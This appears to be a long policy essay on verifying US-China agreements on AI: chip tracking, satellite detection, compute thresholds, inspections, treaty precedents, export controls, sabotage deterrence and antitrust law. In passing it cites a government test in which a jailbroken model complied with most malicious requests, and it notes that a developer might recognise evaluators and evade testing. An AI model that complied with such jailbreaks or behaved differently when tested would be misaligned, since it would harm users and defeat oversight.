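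A verifier might be an international agency or the rival government. It needs to know where the AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026). The institute wants governments to halt work on superintelligence.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four checks. Each party would first declare its large clusters, meaning groups of chips that work together, and say what it used them for. The verifier would then check that:

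- the declared work took place as described;
- the work followed the rules, for example because the model passed the agreed tests;
- the declared clusters did no other large jobs;
- the party has no large clusters that it did not declare.

A party that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. Suppose inspectors are certain to catch any misuse of a declared cluster but have a one-in-ten chance of finding a hidden one. A determined cheat would build a hidden cluster and go undetected nine times out of ten.

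### Chip records, satellites and electricity

Chips are easiest to find when they are new. ASML and TSMC dominate their stages of production, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors in a small number of factories could record each chip and track it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this would work today because nobody could secretly build a factory capable of making frontier chips. As a last resort, governments could stop production.

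Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

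The United States already has a reason to track chips, because it restricts their export. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes inspecting foreign data centres by video and auditing the computing power that cloud companies rent out. These checks would serve American export controls first, but they would also test methods that an international agreement could use.

China may not want to join a system that began as a way of keeping chips from it. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, did not sign. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said her government opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

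Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips launched in 2022, draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

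Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified also draw steady power day and night, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW limit rests on a single study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one near the top of that range would be hard to hide.

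### How large a forbidden training run would be

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's law on frontier models applies, would take about 26,000 H100 chips to finish in 90 days. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision researchers usually count, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they average half their maximum speed, each does about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and the run needs 2.3 million chip-days. At 1 kilowatt per chip, including the equipment around them, the chips would draw 26 MW.

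The assumption of half speed may be optimistic. The main Apertus run did 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations in about 6 million chip-hours on Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100, which works out to a little under a third of an H100's top speed per chip. At that rate the larger run would need about 41,000 chips for 90 days. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a run on them would need fewer chips and less power.

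The largest data centres are far bigger than this. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 MW. That would power nearly a million H100s, which could finish the run in two and a half to four days.

How easily a verifier could catch a forbidden training run depends on where the agreement sets the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which name a number of operations above which training would be illegal. The lowest is in MIRI's draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The table shows what a run at each limit would need, assuming the chips run at half speed.

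| Operations | Proposals that ban larger runs | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | Two | 260,000 | 260 MW |
| 10²⁶ | None | 26,000 | 26 MW |
| 10²⁵ | One | 2,600 | 2.6 MW |
| 10²⁴ | One (MIRI's draft) | 260 | 0.26 MW |

Satellites could help to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations but would be of little use for the two lower limits. MIRI's draft therefore relies on controlling the chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half speed, would take four years to do 10²⁴ operations.

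The Swiss universities could not have trained Apertus under MIRI's treaty, since the model is almost seven times over the treaty's low limit. Scher and colleagues defend a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they would change the number if negotiators learned more.

### Why chip limits weaken over time

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match the 10²⁶ model after one year with about 8,700 H100s running for 90 days. The chips would draw less than 9 MW, which is below the size that satellites find reliably. After three years, the developer would need fewer than 1,000 chips. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language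 models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites, so a run might be spread over many data centres that are each too small for a satellite to notice. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes, to be cautious, that this will soon work almost as well as training in one place. Informants would still help, and so would records of chip sales, which do not depend on the size of a building.

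A limit on training also doesn't cover much of what developers now do with compute. They improve finished models through further training, called post-training, and let models work longer on each question. MIRI's draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, but a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the draft leaves unmonitored, could reach that limit in about five months. Running a finished model involves no training, so a company could set thousands of copies of a legal model to work on AI research without breaking any training limit, even if the treaty was meant to prevent that.

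People who want verification draw different conclusions from this. Baker and colleagues think no fixed limit will hold indefinitely, but that a treaty could oversee the newest models long enough for others to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. Scher and colleagues want a treaty to restrict research into better algorithms too, so that the limit remains effective.

Checking research is much more intrusive than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher says some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable. Inspectors would have to find out which ideas scientists were working on, and a government could easily abuse that power.

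### Checking how a data centre uses its chips

After finding a data centre, inspectors still have to learn what its chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. This gap is serious because the largest data centre could finish a 10²⁶ run between two weekly visits. MIRI's draft would initially give inspectors continuous access to the chips.

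Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early design for checking compliance between visits. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training. The developer would keep records detailed enough to show how its training produced each snapshot, and an inspector could later check the snapshots against the records. Chip sales would also be tracked, so that nobody could avoid the system by collecting unregistered chips. The design did not apply to ordinary consumer devices.

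Using chips to check compliance works only if their owners cannot tamper with them. Some recent chips have security features that could help, such as Confidential Computing, which lets an inspector test a model without seeing its parameters. Baker and colleagues doubt that these features are strong enough to stop a determined state. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

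A verifier could avoid trusting the chips by attaching separate devices to them. Some would copy a sample of the data that passes between chips, and others would measure the chips' power use. The verifier could then rerun random pieces of the declared training on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results did not match, or the chips had used more power than the declared work required, the verifier would have grounds for suspicion. The measurements are imprecise, so a small violation could go unnoticed. Precise checks might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

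Monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world would need fewer devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the time and a hash, a short code that changes if the data change, of everything that enters or leaves. When the verifier asked, the developer would have to show that its declared work accounted for the traffic. This would be evidence of what the chips did, but the verifier would still have to judge whether the agreement allowed it.

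### Employees and independent evaluators

Large AI projects involve many people, and some of them might report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers meet employees regularly, accept anonymous reports and offer rewards. Verifiers could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. These measures need no new technology, so governments could start them quickly. Their success would depend on how many people a violation requires and how loyal those people are, and the number may fall as AI takes over more of the work.

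Independent evaluators could check that a model passes the agreed tests. Testing a company's public products from outside isn't enough, because it would not cover unreleased models and a dishonest developer might recognise the tester. This supports putting evaluators inside companies, as Senator Kelly wants. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried out tests on Confidential Computing hardware. Evaluators would also need good tests, and Baker and colleagues consider the existing ones limited.

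The companies that signed the White House accord have promised a modest form of compliance checking. On 3 December 2026, after a meeting with officials, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, carries the White House statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

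An auditor hired by OpenAI might reassure Washington, but Beijing would have little reason to believe the results. An international agreement would need evaluators that both governments trust, and neither government is well prepared to supply them. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of CAISSI, the main American testing body, at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute. China has no single body of this kind, and several agencies share the supervision of AI.

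### How long the methods would take to develop

Harack and colleagues assessed which agreements governments could verify now, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Now | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
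| Rules on AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A joint laboratory would be fairly easy to verify, because its members would see how it used their contributions. But a promise by members to close their own frontier programmes would raise the same difficulties as a limit on training. The understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions is among the hardest to check, because it concerns how armies use weapons that are mobile and secret.

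Harack and colleagues say that "a few years" of intense work might be enough to make it possible to check compliance with rules on data centres. Governments would have to install verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run tests without revealing secrets. Baker and colleagues give no date, but say that determined states will probably be able to get around the technical methods until researchers solve a list of open problems.

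Governments don't have to wait for all of this technology before signing an agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Relying on inspections makes verification depend more on politics, because a state has to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres. Some American and Chinese researchers are working on verification together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

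### Whether earlier treaties could detect cheating

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and outsiders struggled to detect cheating. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. His case supports relying on informants, but it also shows how long a very large workforce can keep a secret in a closed society.

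The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, who confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile in 2023. They had more trouble with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, but investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017. Inspection rights also do little if governments are unwilling to use them. Members may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

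Cheating was easier to detect under the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed and monitored the gates of a missile factory in each country. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty possible. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and detection alone did not bring Russia back into compliance. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

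The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had the best means of detecting violations because anyone can sample the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

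Unlike a nuclear test in the atmosphere, a training run leaves no trace in the air. Very large runs currently take place at a few conspicuous sites, as missile production does. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, verification will become more like the search for biological weapons, which may require only a small laboratory and which outsiders depend on informants to find.

### Penalties for breaking an agreement

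The less likely a verifier is to catch a cheat, the larger the penalty has to be. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a penalty of just over one point is enough if the verifier catches every cheat. The penalty has to be more than two points if it catches half of them, and more than ten if it catches one in ten.

Baker and colleagues list several possible penalties. The other parties could stop complying themselves, impose economic sanctions, restrict exports or withdraw security guarantees. At the extreme, they could attack the offending data centres with software or bombs. Most of these penalties would also hurt the countries that imposed them, so they work best as threats that nobody has to carry out. Because evidence is often ambiguous, and a government may not know whether a company acted on its own, Baker and colleagues suggest milder steps first, such as asking for an explanation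 or demanding that a cluster be paused.

The United States could not threaten to cut China off from its best chips, because it already restricts them. An agreement could first restore some of the supply, subject to inspection, so that China would have something to lose. Other agreements have used benefits in this way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the international bodies for chemical weapons and nuclear energy help their members with peaceful uses of chemistry and nuclear power.

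The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but they would find it much harder to discipline a great power such as the United States or China. MIRI's draft gives the main decisions to a council whose first members are those two countries, and the council generally acts only by consensus. If penalties also required consensus, either country could veto its own punishment. The other could still act alone or leave the agreement, as the United States left the INF Treaty.

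Sanctions might also come too late, because a state that already had the chips could break the agreement openly and train a powerful model before they had much effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this objection. They say a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed the existing chips and dismantled the supply chain. They prefer to monitor the chips so that people can keep using today's AI, and they rely on governments to respond quickly to a breach.

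## Security objections to cooperating with a rival power

Even an agreement that inspectors could check perfectly might leave the leading country worse off. American critics of cooperation think China would gain more than the United States from an agreement both sides kept, and would find it easier to cheat. Some also think the United States is safer with a long lead than with any agreement on offer.

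### Who gains from a slowdown

Suppose American laboratories lead Chinese ones by eight months, and both governments forbid any model more capable than the best American one. Chinese laboratories can keep working until they reach the ceiling, so the lead disappears after about eight months. This is the problem of relative gains. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) argues that it often stops states from making agreements that would benefit both, because a partner may later become an enemy.

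Seth Center led the American delegation at the 2024 Geneva talks on AI. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he says China may treat American companies' warnings as an opportunity for Chinese firms to sell their models around the world while the United States agonises over AI. He adds that if Chinese leaders take safety seriously, they will read the warnings as applying to their own companies too.

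The best reply is that the result depends on the form of the limit. If the agreement halves everyone's speed instead of setting a ceiling, the same work takes Chinese laboratories sixteen months, and the American lead doubles in time. Negotiators could look for an arrangement in between that kept the gap at about eight months, such as a slowdown combined with more chips for China. Such a deal would be hard to write and likely to cause disputes, because nobody can measure the speed of progress precisely.

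The importance of relative gains is also open to dispute. Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, showed that states should worry about relative gains when a partner could use its gains to attack or coerce them. AI may well meet that condition. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, claims that a government could put a new ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, into military use within weeks. If that is true, China has just as much reason to fear an American lead. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, writes in *Triumph or Procrastination?* (War on the Rocks) that China suspects the United States of using talk of safety to keep it in second place.

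### Secrecy and broken promises

Critics also argue that an authoritarian government can hide a breach more easily than a democracy. China has no free press or independent courts, and an engineer who reported a secret training run would risk prison. The Soviet Union, for example, hid its biological weapons programme for years.

China's record on AI partly supports the critics. Center says the Chinese delegates in Geneva were professional and courteous but chose to "play for geopolitical advantage". He advises American negotiators to have a way to test and verify whatever China agrees to. Bresnick doubts that the new channel for reporting incidents will be useful, because China has difficulty sharing information during a crisis.

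Bresnick's doubt counts more against a hotline than against a limit on training. A hotline works only if governments volunteer bad news, while inspectors and chip records can reveal things a government would rather hide. Democracies can keep large secrets too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, and Harry Truman did not know its purpose while he was vice president.

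China also has reason to distrust American promises. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which reduces Trump's ability to deliver what he has promised Xi, according to Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, which quotes her, also describes an open dispute between the Treasury and Commerce Departments over chip exports. Guo says Chinese officials see the infighting and "don't really know who they can talk to". An agreement ratified by the Senate would reassure Beijing more than an understanding between two presidents, but it would be much harder to get.

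### Third countries and open-weight models

A deal between two countries would not bind the others. A company could move its training to a country that had not signed, and a criminal anywhere could download an open-weight model. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

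But Anthropic also says that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories trying to build the most capable models. If so, an agreement between the two would, for now, cover every developer able to train the most dangerous models. It would also limit how capable later open-weight models could be, since developers can't release a model more capable than anyone has trained, but governments could not recall models already published.

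The United States and China could also act together to restrain everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union did much of the drafting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while aiming thousands of warheads at each other, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Washington and Beijing have a similar interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. The comparison is imperfect because AI models are files that can be copied easily, while enriching uranium takes large industrial plants.

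### Talks as a way to buy time

Some critics worry more about what the United States would put off during negotiations than about what China would sign. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, says in the Los Angeles Times' *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump's summitry* (2026) that Xi uses his relationship with Trump to "forestall future competitive actions". Rush Doshi says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026) that Xi wants to keep relations stable for the rest of Trump's term and use the time better than the United States does.

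Some evidence supports this. Trump put off tougher chip limits before he went to Shenzhen, according to American press reports cited by CNA, and he told reporters that "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held back new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing to the United States. That bargain was part of the trade truce and came before the two countries agreed to a dialogue on AI. Washington also gained from the delay, because American factories need the minerals.

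The talks did not stop the United States from tightening its export controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A government that fears delay can refuse to postpone export controls during safety talks and can set a deadline for the talks to produce results, but China then has less reason to negotiate.

Waiting is also risky. Six days after Trump's state dinner for Xi, Jeffrey Prescott of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026). He warns that people may remember the September summit as a "fatal blunder" because the two governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action.

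### How much the relationship can bear

Experts who disagree about China mostly agree that the two governments will not limit AI development soon. Chris McGuire says in VOA's report that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a deal that would stop it from trying. He thinks September's results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. Kyle Chan expects a narrow focus on serious harm, and Melanie Sisson hopes for a modest first agreement.

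Paul Triolo is the most hopeful of the four. He thinks an incident channel could stay useful even when relations are very tense, as long as both sides protect the sensitive information shared through it. That condition is hard to meet, because a frank account of how an AI agent broke into a network also reveals to the rival what the agent can do. In his 2025 essay for The Cairo Review, Triolo went much further, proposing regular talks between the two governments about artificial general intelligence, looser controls on the chips that run finished models, and Chinese membership of the Frontier Model Forum, through which American developers cooperate on safety.

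Two Chinese experts were cautious after the Shenzhen meeting. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, called it the friendliest of the year but said it "will not alter the fundamental choices the US has made" about competing with China, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Guo told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after the scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly ended up in China.

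These are predictions about what the two governments will accept, and a serious accident could change them. They don't show that a stronger agreement would be harmful. Center rules out a "mega treaty" to slow AI but favours cooperation on narrow national security risks.

### Lead first, negotiate later

Bessent and Anthropic both say that the United States should stay ahead, but for different reasons. Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as The Straits Times reported. On this view, a better American model finds security holes in American software before a Chinese model can exploit them. Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, offers some support for this. Mozilla used the model to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in its Firefox browser in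 one month as its monthly average in 2025.

Anthropic also claims that a lead makes cooperation easier. It argues that in a close race companies skip safety tests and governments hesitate to regulate. If the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from copying American models and promotes AI exports, it may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Democracies could use that time to set the rules, and the United States would have more leverage over China. Amodei made a bolder version of this proposal in a late 2024 essay quoted by The Cairo Review. A coalition of democracies would gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the offer.

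Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells closed models that compete with cheap Chinese ones. Nathan Leamer, in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, accuses the company of using national security to justify rules that would entrench it. Leamer has an interest too, because he runs Build American AI, an advocacy group that opposes much of the regulation Anthropic supports. He argues more convincingly that most businesses don't need the most capable model. China could become the world's default supplier with models that are good enough and much cheaper, even if the United States kept its lead at the frontier.

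A more serious problem with using a lead to buy time for safety is that American frontier developers are, by Amodei's own account, rarely more than a few months apart. Even if the United States were two years ahead of China, OpenAI could not pause for long without falling behind Anthropic. The lead would help safety only if a law or a pacing agreement made all the American companies slow down together. *2028* proposes neither, although Amodei has since called for the industry to coordinate its pace.

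It is also unclear whether a country that is far behind would negotiate. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs when it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. Stalin might have refused any plan, so this is weak evidence of how Xi would respond. The INF Treaty is an opposite example because it followed the deployment of new American missiles in Europe in 1983, though the Soviet Union also had missiles of its own to trade.

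### Export controls

Export controls pose the hardest problem for anyone who wants both an American lead and an agreement with China. They slow China's progress, which might give American developers time for safety work, but Chinese officials take them as proof that the United States wants to hold China down.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Anthropic had cited a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips they could not legally import. The companies could do this because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule.

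The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running at half speed for 90 days, they would do about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of what it took to train Apertus. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 34 times as many chips over the same period.

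The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold. Shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a licence too, although American companies are exempt. Enforcement depends heavily on data centres checking who their customers are and who owns those customers.

If these checks work, the rule could matter a great deal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times. China could not easily replace this computing power at home. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also quotes Chinese executives complaining of a chip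 shortage, which is fairly good evidence because it contradicts the official Chinese line that the controls are futile.

But controls also encourage China to make its own chips. The day after the announcement, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while those of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it may buy with a licence, because it is building its own supply. He thinks China is many years behind. Triolo expects the pressure on China to ease as domestic production grows. If he is right, the controls will delay China less each year.

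Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China has retaliated before. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next month China tightened its controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. The two governments then shelved both measures.

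Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that American policy was "driven by both domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles". The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, but an analyst in Taiwan quoted by CNA also sees an internal power struggle more than a confrontation between countries. If Beijing believes this, it has a reason to wait for Trump to overrule his officials instead of ending the talks.

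Triolo argues that American controls block cooperation on safety because no set of rules can work worldwide without China. This overstates what happened in November 2026, when the Chinese account of Trump and Xi's meeting promised more cooperation on AI even though the rule took effect that day. The controls may still have made that cooperation shallower. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* noted that the dispute might affect the first dialogue on AI safety, which officials had expected to hold that week.

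China cannot earn relief from the chip controls by behaving well. Trump told Fox News that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The sale would depend on the chips' age, however careful China's laboratories had been. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that the main question for American policy was how to keep China behind in chips "for as long as possible". A Chinese official would reasonably conclude from these statements that no safety promise will restore access to the chips. Washington could use the controls to support an agreement by offering some chips in return for inspections, but it would have to accept a smaller lead.

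### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose a way to restrain the race without relying on trust. If one state tried to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, in the extreme, bomb the data centre. Each state would know this and hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers because data centres are easy to damage.

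The threat of sabotage restrains the United States too. Washington can't simply build a decisive lead in AI and negotiate afterwards if China would sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept this and oppose a crash programme to build superintelligence. They still want the United States to compete by making more of its own chips, and to stop terrorists from obtaining advanced AI.

Deterrence has the same problem as verification, since a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found. The state also has to judge when ordinary progress has become an attempt at dominance. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI models improve every few months and no single release clearly crosses a line. An engineer who sees a training run fail may not know whether the cause was a software bug or sabotage by Chinese intelligence. Inspections would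 make these judgements safer, so deterrence would probably work better alongside an agreement than in place of one.

Triolo considers the same threat one of the main dangers of the race. He warns that uncertainty about who is close to AGI could prompt attacks on data centres, and that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the best American-designed chips, if it thought American companies were about to reach AGI. Hendrycks and his colleagues hope that agreeing in advance on which kinds of sabotage are tolerable, and building data centres far from cities, would reduce such risks. But a government that feared losing everything might not wait for a mild response to work.

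### A single national project

A government could also merge its frontier developers into one programme. The commission that advised Congress to fund a project modelled on the Manhattan Project wanted to reach AGI, but a merger could also improve safety by ending the race between American companies, so that the United States could use any lead over China for careful testing. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that only a government project could protect the most powerful models from foreign spies.

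Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) answer the security case for a national superintelligence project in *The Manhattan Trap*. People who favour such a project usually believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might race harder, sabotage the project or go to war before it succeeded. Racing would also leave less time to make the system safe, and a government that won would hold enough power to endanger its own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game.

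The argument depends on Beijing also believing that AI could give a decisive advantage. If Chinese leaders regard AI mainly as a way to make factories more productive, as their public plans suggest, an American project might not alarm them, and the United States might finish before they changed their minds. But the project would be strong evidence that Washington expected a decisive advantage, and its size would make it hard to hide.

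The original Manhattan Project also continued after the reason for starting it had gone. American scientists began it because they feared a German bomb, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for this reason, but almost everyone else stayed. Secrecy did not preserve the American lead either, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing the designs to the Soviet Union.

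## What breaking up a technology monopoly would mean in AI

A break-up would divide power, whereas a national project would merge the American laboratories. Before an American court can order a break-up, the government has to prove that the company broke the law, not just that it is powerful, and then that splitting it is the right remedy. By September 2026 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), were "0-3" in trying to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

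### What the government has to prove

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits monopolisation. Being large is not an offence, and neither is having a monopoly. In a 1966 case against the alarm company Grinnell, the Supreme Court required proof of two things:

- The company has monopoly power, roughly the power to raise prices or shut out competitors, in a defined market.
- It gained or kept that power by wilful conduct, and not through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

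Judges usually infer monopoly power from market share. In a 1945 case about aluminium, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a 90% share was enough, 60 or 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly too little. Lawyers still use his numbers as a rough guide.

Suppose one laboratory built a much better model than the others and customers left its rivals. People worried about concentrated power fear this outcome most, but under the conduct requirement it would be lawful unless the laboratory had also used improper means, such as contracts that stopped customers from buying elsewhere.

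Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions, including partial stakes, that may substantially lessen competition. The government has to prove only a likely effect. The chemical company du Pont bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake gave du Pont an unfair advantage in selling paint and fabrics to General Motors, and in 1961 it ordered du Pont to give up the shares. The case is the closest precedent for forcing cloud companies to give up their stakes in AI laboratories, but it took 12 years.

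A judge who finds a violation of section 2 still has to choose a remedy. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in the Microsoft case in 2001 that a break-up requires a "significant causal connection" between the unlawful conduct and the monopoly. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that this is harder to prove than the violation itself. If a company broke the law but owes most of its position to good products, the court will probably order it to stop the unlawful conduct rather than break it up.

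### How European law differs

European law also lets a company dominate a market but prohibits it from abusing that position. The Court of Justice presumes dominance at a market share of 50%, which is lower than American judges usually require. The European Commission investigates and decides cases itself, and the company can appeal to the courts.

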